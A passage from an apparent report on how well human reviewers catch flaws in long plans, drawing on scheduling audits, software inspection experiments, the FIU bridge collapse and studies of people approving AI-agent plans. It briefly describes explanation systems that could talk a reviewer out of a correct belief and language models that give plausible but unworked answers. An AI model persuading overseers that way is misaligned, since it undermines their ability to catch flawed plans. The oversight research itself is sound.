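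Software can check some of this, but not whether the schedule includes all the work. GAO's *Best Practice 5* describes how to test the links between steps by making one step much longer and seeing whether the milestones that depend on it move. If they don't, a link is probably missing.

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which monitors contractors for the US Department of Defense, has a more mechanical test with 14 measures. Several of them have numerical thresholds, which DCMA's *Earned Value Management System (EVMS) Program Analysis Pamphlet (PAP)* (2012) sets out:

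| What the analyst counts | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Steps with no predecessor or no successor | At most 5% |
| Links in which one step must finish before the next starts | At least 90% |
| Links that let a step start before its predecessor has finished ("leads") | None |
| Steps with a fixed date that can override their dependencies | At most 5% |
| Steps with more than 44 working days of float | At most 5% |
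| Steps that last more than 44 working days | At most 5% |

A 5% limit would still allow 200 unlinked steps in the hospital plan, and the laboratory switch-off could be one of them. The switch-off would also pass if it had the wrong predecessor, such as "notify the vendor". DCMA therefore tells its analysts that technical leads still have to verify that the links make sense. It treats a failed measure as a reason to investigate, and the contractor may not have to correct it. GAO's *DOD Defense Contract Management Agency* likewise calls the thresholds a starting point for analysis.

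DCMA's *critical path test* resembles GAO's experiment. The analyst adds a delay to a step and checks that the finish date moves by the same amount, after allowing for float. In the four-step case, adding 20 days to training uses up its one day of float and moves the finish by 19 days, from day 8 to day 27. The schedule passes even if the planner forgot that the test load needs trained staff, because training is still linked to the switchover. The test finds steps with no route to the finish, but it can overlook a missing link when the step still reaches the finish by another route.

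### Do better schedules finish on time?

There is little evidence that these tests predict how projects turn out. Stott's (2021) master's dissertation, *An investigation into the relationship between schedule quality and project success*, applied the 14-point assessment to 198 UK construction schedules and compared the results with whether the projects finished on time. A regression on the criteria together found no statistically significant linear relationship with delay. Bad weather or design changes by the client can delay a project with an excellent schedule, and a very bad schedule might do harm even if small differences between ordinary ones don't matter. Still, a strong, simple effect would probably have been visible in 198 projects.

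In *Assessing Critical Quality Metrics for Successful Baseline Construction Scheduling*, Bivans and Choi (2022) reported a more favourable result, that seven of 20 common measures significantly affected a schedule's success. They studied only 12 schedules, so one or two unusual projects could account for several of these effects.

Individual projects suggest why a score might predict so little. *Assessment of construction baseline schedule quality in transportation projects* (Jamal, Abdelaty and colleagues, 2026) used daily work reports to reconstruct what happened on four American road projects. One contractor's schedule passed 11 of 17 common measures but only one of the seven GAO practices that the researchers applied. The schedule omitted eight activities that the crews later carried out, and it had no links between several major activities, such as crushing stone and laying the road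 surface. The project finished 61 days late. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for a larger study, that a schedule can follow most of the recommended practices and still put the work in an unrealistic order.

They nevertheless recommend that highway agencies refuse any schedule that doesn't meet minimum requirements. This is a defensible way to save reviewers' time, since software can compute most of the measures in seconds and a plan with hundreds of loose ends isn't ready for a human reader. But the hospital's reviewer should infer very little from a pass, because these tests all concern the structure and timing of the work.

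### Asking why the plan does this and not that

Researchers in automated planning have tried to let people question a plan instead of just reading it. These researchers mostly study programs that plan from a formal model, which lists the possible actions and what each one requires and changes. The program searches for a sequence of these actions that reaches the goal.

A *contrastive explanation* answers a question of the form "Why A rather than B?", where A is in the plan and B is what the user expected. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) shows how a program can turn the question into a new planning problem. In the four-step case, it would go like this:

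1. The reviewer asks why the test load starts before training has finished, rather than afterwards.
2. The program adds the reviewer's alternative to the model as a constraint, so that the test load can't start until training is complete.
3. The planner solves the problem again and produces a hypothetical plan.
4. The program compares the two plans. The alternative takes 11 days and the original takes eight.

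The method covers seven kinds of question drawn from a user study. A user can ask why a step is in the plan or missing from it, why the planner chose one action over another, why two steps are in a particular order, and why a step happens when it does.

A reviewer who learns how the alternative compares could still easily draw the wrong conclusion. "Your way takes three days longer" is correct within the planner's model, but if the model omits the need for trained staff, the answer makes a flawed plan look like the efficient choice. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) mentions another limit: a contrastive explanation may not suit somebody who wants to know what an action requires, or how the steps depend on one another. In a plan with 4,000 steps, the reviewer also has to work out which questions are worth asking.

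*Model reconciliation* addresses the disagreement behind such questions. In the planner's model, the test load needs only the exported records, while the reviewer believes that it also needs trained staff. The program compares the two models and typically looks for the fewest changes to the reviewer's model that would make the plan look right. Here it would find one difference and might report, "The test load is automatic and doesn't need trained staff." This either corrects the reviewer's belief or, if it is false, shows the reviewer where the plan is wrong.

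The method usually has a less neutral purpose. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey, describes the aim as changing the user's model to convince the user that the plan is good. A system built for that purpose could talk the reviewer out of a correct belief. For an approval, it would be better to show first where the reviewer's model and the planner's model differ, and let the people who know the laboratory decide which to correct. The survey also describes work in the opposite direction, adding the user's constraints to the planner's model.

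Neither method is easy to apply to the agents that write plans today. A language model usually has no explicit list of actions and requirements that a program can change and solve again. If the reviewer asks it why it didn't do B, it can write a plausible paragraph without working out what B would involve. The reviewer could instead have it write the alternative plan in full, then compare the two plans with ordinary software. The reviewer's own model is also mostly in their head, although recording their view before seeing the plan, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, puts part of it on paper.

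### How developers read plans, and a format that allows for it

Felder and colleagues built a tool called Waypoint on the assumption that reviewers will read selectively. They first interviewed ten software practitioners from their own professional networks about the plans that coding agents gave them.

Of the ten reviewers, six skimmed plans, limited their time or moved straight through the review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then inspected the resulting code line by line. Another would read a page at most, and later estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved half an hour during deployment. Five of the ten had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result.

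The interviews also suggest that a reviewer could read every line of a plan carefully and still miss a constraint that the agent had never seen. One developer received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its own wiki. Another developer said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

A Waypoint plan starts with the expected result, what is out of scope, and a list of the code, documents and outside systems that the agent inspected or couldn't reach. The agent must then label each important assumption by its support: evidence from the project's files, a claim from a named outside source, a check planned for later, or no support. For any assumption without evidence from the files, the plan must either link to a check or state what happens if the assumption is false.

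In the hospital plan, an entry of this kind might read: "Patient numbers are unique across the group. Unsupported. If false, the new system will merge different patients' records." Even a reviewer skimming the plan would probably stop there, and a database administrator could check for duplicate numbers in a few minutes.

Significant decisions get a similar entry, with the agent's choice, its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. This is a contrastive explanation written in advance, although the agent picks the contrast. The agent can also flag a decision that departs from the request or affects something sensitive, such as a security boundary. Each phase ends with yes-or-no tests. For tests that software can decide, the plan gives the command and the expected result, and it marks the rest for a person to judge. The agent's detailed instructions stay in the same file, in sections the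 reviewer can open.

Before showing the plan, the agent rereads it twice, first to find unstated assumptions and then to move unnecessary detail out of sight. The first pass matters more for safety but is hard to verify. If the agent doesn't realise that it is assuming something about patient numbers, it won't list that assumption, and a long list of others may lead the reviewer to think the list is complete.

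The reviewer can comment on any passage, edit it, add or remove tests, and reject individual assumptions and decisions. Waypoint treats anything the reviewer doesn't reject as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this to avoid a long series of confirmation prompts, because one developer they interviewed had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" at them. The drawback is that an assumption nobody read looks the same in the record as one somebody considered carefully.

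### Waypoint against ordinary plan modes

The researchers then compared Waypoint with the plan modes built into Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen people took part, and 14 had five years' experience or less. Each planned two new features for an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew: a recoverable "trash" for deleted bookmarks, and manual ordering of bookmarks in a list. They used Waypoint for one feature and the built-in mode for the other, with order and pairing balanced across participants. Half used Claude Code throughout and half used Codex. A session ended when the participant accepted the plan.

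Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the built-in modes. Both figures include the time the agent spent revising the plan, so they overstate how long people were reading. The extra time with Waypoint didn't come from sending the plan back more often, because participants asked for 21 rounds of revision in each condition.

They did put more into each round. The researchers split the participants' comments and messages into individual requests, questions and endorsements, and counted 83 with Waypoint and 54 without it:

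| What the participant addressed | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Explicit approval of a passage | 8 | 0 |

The shift towards tests is larger than the extra time alone would explain. Tests and evidence account for 24% of the Waypoint items and 11% of the others. Part of the reason may be that Waypoint shows a checklist with room for another entry, which prompts people to add one. Tests added for this reason would still be useful, since they can catch flaws the reviewer overlooked, provided that the agent runs them. In seven of the 32 sessions, the participant raised nothing.

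People using Waypoint mostly preferred to tell the agent what to change, leaving 56 comments and editing the plan's text directly only twice. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), users of a prototype could describe a change in words or alter the plan's structure themselves, and they combined the two. How often people use each option may depend on how easy the tool makes it.

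After each session, participants rated statements from 1 to 5. With Waypoint, they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (an average of 3.88, against 3.38 with the other tool). They also felt more in control (4.13 against 3.25) and better able to judge the plan's assumptions (3.81 against 3.13). When asked to choose between the two tools at the end, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

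Their quiz results don't support that impression. After each session they answered three questions from memory and rated how well they understood the plan they had just approved. Neither the quiz scores nor the ratings differed significantly between the two conditions.

Waypoint also scales poorly, which the study could not show because the researchers chose features small enough to review in one sitting. If each of the 200 packages in the hospital plan came with three assumptions, the reviewer would have 600 to read, which would take ten hours at a minute each. The planner would have to merge duplicates and put first the assumptions that would have the worst consequences if wrong.

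### When confidence rises and understanding does not

One explanation for these results is that Waypoint made people overconfident. A page of labelled assumptions and tests looks like careful work, and a reviewer who has spent 18 minutes on a plan may feel that the effort has improved it. Felder and colleagues cite research in which the plans people preferred were not reliably the ones that helped them.

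The confidence may also have been justified. The Waypoint plans contained more of the tests that participants had asked for, and a person can reasonably trust a plan with better tests without understanding the code any better. The hospital's reviewer doesn't need to know how the new database stores allergies, but does need to know that somebody will compare a sample of patients before the switchover. Felder and colleagues call this "justified delegation", meaning approving a particular proposal because of its stated terms and evidence rather than general trust in the agent.

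We can't tell from the quiz which of these explanations is right. Two of its three questions were about how the existing software worked, and only one was about the plan. With three questions and 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real but moderate improvement. The increase in readiness is also uncertain. It was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the researchers tested many ratings separately, and some differences of that size will appear by chance.

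The study's main limitation is that it gave people hardly any opportunity to approve a bad plan. The researchers planted no flaws, every session ended with an accepted plan, and the code that agents later wrote from all 32 plans passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. Greater willingness to approve is harmless when nearly every plan is good enough. In terms of the Bayes calculation, the study suggests that Waypoint might raise the approval rate for sound plans, but it provides almost no information about the rate for seriously flawed ones.

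An experiment with planted flaws could provide that information without being very large. If reviewers approved 50% of flawed plans in the ordinary format and 20% in the new one, about 40 independent reviews of flawed plans in each format would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment would also need to include sound plans, since a format that made reviewers reject every plan would score perfectly on the flawed ones.

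## What engineering reviewers catch and what they miss

Much of the evidence about what reviewers find comes from structural engineering and software, where people have checked long technical documents for decades. Like the hospital plan, these have many parts that depend on one another, and reviewers have to find problems before anyone acts on the documents.

A review's *detection rate* is the share of flaws in the reviewed material that it finds. This differs from the share of flawed plans that a reviewer refuses. A reviewer with a 57% chance of finding any given flaw will approve a plan with one serious flaw 43% of the time, but a plan with three only 8% of the time, provided the chances are independent.

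### Counting the flaws nobody found

A review's detection rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws it missed. Companies usually treat all the flaws anyone has found by the end of the project as the total, which overstates the rate if any remain hidden. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes an insurance company that had found 46 defects in a program after six months of use. Inspections had caught 38 of them, a detection rate of 82%. If the program still contained 20 undiscovered defects, the true rate was 38 out of 66, or 58%.

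Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the flaws themselves, so they know how many there are. The result still depends on which flaws they choose. Almost any reviewer would notice a step that switches on a feed that is already running, but very few would question a sentence about patient numbers. Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may also look harder than usual.

### Looking, noticing and objecting

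A flaw can get past a reviewer who never looks at the part that contains it, who looks but doesn't notice it, or who notices it but doesn't object. In the hospital case, the reviewer might skip the laboratory steps, or read "switch off the old feed" without realising that the new one isn't running yet. Or they might notice the problem and say nothing because the project manager has already announced the date.

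Most experiments measure only whether reviewers notice flaws, because the participants read the whole document and nobody minds if they report a problem. To stop a flaw in a real plan, a reviewer has to read the step that contains it, notice the flaw and object. If the reviewer reads 12% of the steps, notices 57% of the flaws in them and objects to 90% of the flaws they notice, they will stop about 6% of serious flaws that are confined to one step. Training the reviewer to notice every flaw would raise this only to about 11%.

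### Checking structural calculations

In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) studied three ways to check an engineer's work. In self-checking, engineers recheck their own calculations. In independent detailed checking, somebody else works through them. In overview checking, an engineer judges whether the whole design looks right, without repeating every calculation.

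Stewart and Melchers surveyed practising engineers about the two kinds of checking by another person. One survey used wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame, with several planted errors. They compared how often engineers found an error with its size, its effect on the finished design, and the time spent checking. Other researchers' simple formulas did not fit the results well, so Stewart and Melchers developed their own, in which detection depends on the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. They describe the results as preliminary and the data as limited.

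Small errors in a plan can have serious effects, and a check that mainly catches large errors will miss them. If the hospital plan gives the number of patients as 40 million, the reviewer will probably notice, but the mistake may be harmless if no step uses the figure. If two hospitals use some of the same patient numbers, that looks like a small clerical detail but could do more harm.

The data on self-checking came from undergraduates rechecking their own exam answers, so any difference between self-checking and independent checking in these data could be due to comparing students with professionals. There is good reason to expect people to overlook their own mistakes, since someone who made a false assumption probably still believes it, but this comparison can't show how large the effect is.

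Researchers have also studied structures that failed. *Checking Models in Structural Design* attributes a large proportion of structural failures to human error in design and argues that adequate checking could have averted many of them. It cites several analyses of past failures, including a 1976 study by Matousek and Schneider at ETH Zurich. Such analyses help identify which errors cause failures, but they are a poor way to estimate how often reviewers catch errors. Investigators know where the flaw is, so they can overestimate how visible it was beforehand. They also see only the flaws that got past the checks and did damage.

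*Practical examples of successful design review* (Brehm, Wetzel and colleagues, 2019) calls design review the most effective way to remove human errors from a design. Its examples can show how a good reviewer works, but they include only successful reviews, so we can't use them to estimate how often reviews fail.

### What a simulation adds

de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building. They divided the work into small tasks, such as consulting a regulation or calculating a value, and gave each a probability of error. The program then ran through the design thousands of times, with errors occurring at random.

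Before any checking, 78% of the designs had no errors. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and adding a check by a superior raised it to 89%. The superior's check removed only about a quarter of the faulty designs that remained after self-checking. But for an inexperienced designer working on a frame structure, the superior's check lowered the simulated probability of structural failure by about 70%, from 1.3 to 0.4 in a thousand.

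The simulated superior prevents far more failures than errors because the model has it send back only results that fall outside a realistic range. It therefore catches wildly wrong results but accepts slightly wrong ones. A real reviewer who only asks whether the numbers look plausible might also miss most errors but still prevent many of the worst failures.

This only illustrates how checking could work, because nobody observed engineers catching these errors. De Haan and colleagues warn that the error probabilities are subjective and that the results are useful only for comparing design processes.

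### Where the 57% comes from

In software, an *inspection* is a formal review in which people read a document or code to find defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review that found inspections catch on average only 57% of the defects in code and design documents.

Reported results vary widely around the average. Briand and colleagues give 57% as the "most likely value" for both design and code inspections, with ranges of 25% to 84% for design and 19% to 70% for code. They chose these values for a simulation. For code, they averaged the reports after excluding the highest and lowest, and for design, they took the midpoint of two figures. The 57% is therefore a reasonable summary of a few published reports, but it doesn't apply to every review.

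Published defect detection rates for inspections may well be too high. Briand and colleagues point out that organisations with disappointing results are less likely to publish them or even to collect the data. Most of the figures also come from projects in which nobody knew the true number of defects. One of the lowest rates they list comes from an experiment in which 59 highly experienced professionals tested and inspected a program. Inspection found an average of 38% of the errors.

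Some organisations do much better. A maker of heart pacemakers reported that inspections removed 70% to 90% of the faults it detected during development. This could be due to more careful reviewers, simpler programs, defects that were easier to find, or a counting method that inflated the rate, but we can't tell which from the published rate.

Early review can be worthwhile even if it catches only a modest share of defects. Briand and colleagues estimated that dealing with a defect would most likely take 1.58 hours through design inspection and six hours through testing. In the hospital plan, the difference could be much larger, because staff would have to separate patient records that the new system had already merged.

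### One reviewer, two or four

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran one of the few controlled experiments on a real commercial project. Over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, developers carried out 88 inspections of the code for a compiler, a program that turns code into a form machines can run, built for engineers who worked on telephone switches. The researchers randomly chose whether one team or two would inspect each piece of code, and whether a team would have one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, the programmer sometimes had to repair the defects the first team found before the second began. The reviewers came mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

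Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs that inspected the code separately didn't help, and neither did repairing the defects in between. With two pairs, the repairs lengthened the review from about ten working days to about 20, so the researchers stopped using that arrangement after four inspections.

Four reviewers did no better than two, although they should have found about twice as many defects. On average, each member of a larger team found as many defects alone as each member of a smaller one, and there was almost no overlap between their lists. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams dismissed more issues at their meetings, possibly including real defects that individual reviewers had found.

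The lack of overlap also suggests that individual reviewers missed a lot. If two people each found 57% of the defects independently, both would have found about 40% of the defects on their combined list. In the experiment, the median overlap was zero. Chance could account for some of this, since each piece of code yielded only three or four defects, and reviewers with different interests would overlap less. But a median of zero is hard to reconcile with each person finding most of the defects. Overlap can also be used to estimate how many defects remain, but Porter and colleagues tried this and abandoned it because their reviewers so often found entirely different defects.

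The researchers didn't know how many defects the code contained, so they compared the number found per thousand lines. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison in principle, but only seven inspections had a single reviewer check the code once, and 13 used a team of four, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit from the larger team. The reviewers were also more used to C than to C++, the language the compiler was written in.

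The hospital group has one reviewer, the arrangement that did worst in the experiment. On this evidence, adding a second reviewer would be more worthwhile than adding a third and fourth. Eight hours is also short compared with the time spent in the experiment, where the median inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines of code, including the time of the programmer who wrote it. At that rate, 4,000 lines would take 88 person-hours. The comparison is rough, but a step in a plan is unlikely to need less thought than a line of code.

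### Style complaints and review meetings

Reviewers also spend a lot of effort on things that don't matter much. Only 13% of the issues that individual reviewers at Lucent raised were defects that would make the program work incorrectly or inefficiently. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance. So a hospital reviewer could send back 50 comments without finding anything that could hurt a patient.

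The meetings had less consistent results. In the Lucent experiment, they produced 30% of the defects found. But *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* reports that in an earlier study of 20 design inspections at AT&T, the figure was about 5%. At that rate, reviewers would find 19 of every 20 defects before the meeting started.

Part of the explanation may be that reviewers prepare differently. Developers told McCarthy and colleagues that some reviewers search for defects beforehand and use the meeting to report them, while others read only to get to know the code and start searching at the meeting. Reviewers tended to find many new defects in meetings that certain developers attended, whoever else was there.

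The researchers also went back to their notes on the Lucent meetings, which had enough detail for 40% of the inspections. In those, only 30% of the new defects came up during or just after a visible group discussion, so the meeting may have helped mainly by making people look at the code a second time. To test this, the researchers had 21 graduate students review software specifications. Some teams held a meeting, while others spent the same time on a second individual search. The researchers did not draw firm conclusions from this first run.

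If most of the benefit of a review meeting comes from looking a second time, the hospital's reviewer could get some of it alone by rechecking the riskiest steps the next morning. Organisations seldom ask for this. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half the respondents had never reinspected anything.

### Giving the reviewer a question to answer

Most reviewers at Lucent looked for defects without a checklist or other guide. Researchers have tested whether people find more defects when they read with a particular purpose.

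*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers followed *scenarios*, each with instructions for finding a certain type of defect, such as missing functions. These reviewers found about 35% more defects than reviewers who used a checklist or no set method, and they were no worse at finding types of defect their scenarios didn't cover. Reviewers with a checklist did no better than those with no set method.

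In *perspective-based reading*, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document and produces something that person would need. A reviewer acting as a tester, for example, works through a specification like this:

1. Read a requirement and write a test that would show whether the finished software meets it.
2. Ask whether the document contains all the information needed to write the test.
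3. Look for another requirement that would call for a similar test but the opposite result.
4. Ask whether a programmer could reasonably interpret the requirement in another way.

Someone who has to write a test for "the laboratory feed works" must decide which blood result to send, where it should appear and how soon. They may then discover that these details are missing from the plan.

Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading with professional software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The developers reviewed specifications that were 16 to 27 pages long and contained 15 to 29 planted defects. They first used their usual method, then learned perspective-based reading and used it on different documents. The researchers combined individual results into simulated teams of a designer, a tester and a user. These teams found significantly more of the defects than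 teams using the usual method.

Everyone used the new method second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The researchers chose this order because people who had learned the new method might have been unable to go back to the old one. The developers also never met as teams, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if people in the three roles had argued about a defect.

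Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, found no such advantage. They gave 59 students at Osaka University software design diagrams with 15 planted defects. Students found 69% of the defects with perspective-based reading and 70% with a checklist. In simulated teams of three, the checklist teams did better. The researchers also mention an experiment with 18 people in which perspective-based teams were 41% more effective than checklist teams.

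The Osaka checklist was unusually good, which may explain some of this disagreement. Its 20 questions showed students where to look for each type of defect, giving them almost as much direction as the roles did. The students with a checklist also examined every diagram, while the others saw only those relevant to their role. A checklist team therefore had three chances to find a defect that only one member of a perspective-based team might have seen. Dividing up a document gives each reviewer more time per page, but then no second reviewer checks the same pages.

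Students in Osaka found about 70% of the defects, while highly experienced professionals found 38% in the experiment that Briand and colleagues cite. The students did better because they had a training session on the same system, had up to two hours for 18 to 24 pages, and were looking for defects planted in particular diagrams, not because they were better reviewers. A detection rate depends on the reviewer, the document and the flaws, and it can change greatly if any of them changes.

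### The bridge at Florida International University

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below and killed six people. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had made serious errors in its calculations. An independent engineering firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed and certified the design. The US National Transportation Safety Board explains how this happened in its investigation report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

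Florida required an independent review because the bridge was an unusual type. Under the state's manual, the reviewer had to verify the design using different programs and processes, not just reread the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but the state insisted on a separate firm.

Louis Berger offered to do the review for $110,000. Two competitors asked for $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do it for $61,000 and to finish in seven weeks instead of ten. According to the emails, the scope of the work stayed the same.

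The firm's engineer built a computer model of the completed bridge and analysed the forces in its members, the long concrete pieces that made up its frame. He did not analyse the construction stages or the joints between members. He told investigators he had suggested analysing the joints, but had not agreed a budget and time for this with FIGG. He also said the construction stages were outside his scope, although the state and federal requirements for the review included them.

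Both omissions mattered because the bridge failed at a joint while only partly built. The builders cast the main span beside the road and moved it onto two piers, planning to add a second span and a tower later. At each stage, the structure had different supports and its members carried different forces. A model of the completed bridge includes parts that don't exist yet, so engineers can't use it to check whether the main span is safe on its own.

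Likewise, a reviewer who checks only the hospital group's finished system will miss any period during the switchover when neither laboratory feed is running.

But the bridge's final design was also unsound. FIGG had underestimated the force on the joint and overestimated its strength. One of FIGG's models of the completed bridge predicted larger forces at both ends of the main span than FIGG used in the design, so a careful check of the joints in the finished bridge might also have revealed the problem. In the Hyatt Regency hotel, too, nobody had calculated the strength of the critical connection.

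Louis Berger nevertheless signed a letter certifying that it had independently verified the plans and that they met the requirements. The engineer had apparently seen the gap early on, but the letter didn't mention it. The letter would have been much more useful, though less reassuring, if it had approved only the members of the completed bridge.

The firm also lacked the state's qualification for reviewing complex concrete bridges. Its 2013 application failed because its engineers didn't have the required experience. The state's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and FIGG relied on the firm's assurance that it was qualified.

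### Cracks that everyone could see

People had another chance to prevent the collapse. On 24 February, workers removed the temporary supports under the main span, which then carried its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud crack and found damage at the joint. The damage grew worse after the move. Days before the collapse, the cracks were 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019).

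By then, the engineers and builders had photographs of the cracks and had exchanged messages about them, but the NTSB found that FIGG's lead engineer had failed to recognise what the cracks meant. He also didn't obtain an independent review of the plan to fix them.

That plan was to tighten two steel rods inside the diagonal member that met the deck at the damaged joint. The builders had tightened these rods for the move and loosened them afterwards, as the design required, and the cracking had then increased. Retightening them probably seemed like a way to restore an earlier, safer state. It would press the member down onto the deck, adding friction that would help stop it from sliding. But because the member sloped at only about 32 degrees, tightening the rods also pushed it sideways with about 1.6 times the downward force. The bridge fell just after the workers finished.

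A reviewer could have compared these two forces with very little mathematics, if someone had asked them to and given them enough time before the work began. Plans often change when something goes wrong, and the people changing them are in a hurry. If the hospital's test load fails at midnight, the repair may get less review than any step in the original plan and be more dangerous than most of them.

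The road stayed partly open throughout. The NTSB notes that the lead engineer had the authority to close it, and several other parties also knew about the cracks. ENR, a construction trade magazine, quotes board member Bruce Landsberg, who described the "bridge screaming at everyone that it was failing" and asked why nobody had acted. Perhaps some people were worried but trusted the designer's judgement. More expertise would have helped those who didn't recognise the danger, but anyone who did also needed to be willing to stop the work.

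The engineering firm WJE disputes this account of the cause. It tested full-scale replicas of the joint and concluded that the fundamental cause was the builders' failure to roughen a concrete surface, as Equipment World's *NTSB* reports. Fresh concrete grips a rough surface better than a smooth one. The NTSB agrees that the surface wasn't rough enough, but found that the joint would have been too weak even if it had been. FIGG's drawings called for roughening at some other joints but not at this one. So even if WJE is right, a reviewer could have prevented the collapse by noticing that the instruction was missing.

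### How far these findings apply to plans

The case for giving reviewers a specific question is fairly good, although the results are mixed and the benefit seems to depend on how vague their instructions would otherwise be. Specific questions should also help with plans, because writing a test or tracing what happens if a step fails forces a reader to use the plan rather than just read it. The hospital's reviewer could take the role of a laboratory technician during the switchover and ask where each blood result would go. But this works only if someone thinks of the laboratory, and a reviewer with one role may never see a problem that affects another.

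Expertise probably matters even more for plans than for code. A competent programmer can find many defects from the code alone, but a reviewer can't discover that two hospitals both numbered their patients from one just by reading the plan differently. All the Lucent reviewers were software developers with similar backgrounds, so the experiment on team size did not test what people with different knowledge would add. Its result shouldn't discourage the hospital group from consulting a database administrator, a nurse and a laboratory specialist.

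A second reviewer's independence is valuable mainly when it extends to the assumptions. Two reviewers who each notice 57% of flaws would together notice about 82% if their chances were independent, but still only 57% if they had exactly the same blind spots. If both rely on the planner's statement that patient numbers are unique, they share at least one blind spot. A second reviewer who counts the duplicate numbers in the databases avoids it. Florida's manual required this kind of independence by specifying different programs and processes.

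There is little evidence on how review time affects the number of flaws found. It makes sense that hurried reviewers miss more, and Stewart and Melchers included time in their models, but most of the software experiments gave people enough time. A reviewer who can't finish also covers fewer steps by reading more slowly. Suppose they notice 57% of the flaws at one minute per step. Spending two minutes per step on half as many randomly chosen steps would catch more flaws only if the detection rate more than doubled, which is impossible because it would exceed 100%. Slow reading helps when the reviewer can choose the steps where a flaw would do the most harm, or when a quick reading would reveal almost nothing.

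All these detection rates are probably too high for a 4,000-step plan. The experiments used documents of a few dozen pages or about 300 lines of code, which reviewers could read in full and mostly keep in mind. At 500 words a page, the hospital plan would fill 160 pages. Many of its worst flaws may also be spread across several parts, like the conflict between the two laboratory feeds.

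## What people catch when they review plans written by AI

The inspectors at Lucent and NASA knew their field and usually had time to read everything. People who approve AI plans often have neither the expertise nor the time, and the AI writes fluently whether or not it is right. Several recent studies have tested how well people judge these plans.

### Equal trust in sound and flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones, and acted only in a simulation. Each task had a plan of numbered steps and sub-steps, and three of the six plans had faults.

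The researchers varied human involvement at two points. Half the participants could edit the plan before the assistant carried it out, and the other half could not. Separately, half could approve or correct each action during execution, while the assistant worked alone for the rest. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

Everyone was asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers from the two groups that couldn't edit, and how often the assistant succeeded without human involvement.

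| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (out of 5) | Participants who trusted it | Correct results without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79–89% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | 5 | 94–97% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted about 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones. That gives a ratio of 1 in the Bayes calculation, the same as rubber-stamping. The flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest, so caution about money should have made participants trust them less.

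Some of this trust was reasonable, because the credit card plan usually worked even though it fell short of the researchers' standard. The currency plan is a clearer test because it failed every time. At least 80% of each group still trusted it.

### Editing a plan can make it worse

The fault in the currency plan was structural. The plan put the two transactions the user wanted into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. Participants who could edit plans had learned this rule in a tutorial and had a button for splitting a step in two.

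Editing raised the plan's average rating from 2.0 to about 2.3. The share of correct results rose from zero to 10% when the assistant then worked alone, and to 13% when people also supervised its actions. Some participants repaired the plan, but most did not, even though they had the rule and tool they needed.

Editing made the correct plans slightly worse. In the group that edited plans but didn't supervise execution, the average rating of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3, and the success rate was 75%, compared with 95% when nobody intervened. Across all six tasks, editing lowered the average rating from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, so some may have removed details that the assistant needed. One complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". People who edited also found the work more demanding and felt less confident about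 the plans.

The hospital's reviewer could do similar damage by deleting a second comparison of the allergy lists because it looks like a duplicate. If the first comparison takes place before the final copy and the second after it, the edit removes the only check on the records that doctors will use. After any edit, somebody should check the parts of the plan that depend on the change.

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but when carrying it out, the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan. When people could intervene during execution, correct results rose from 6% to 23%.

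### Preferred plans and helpful plans

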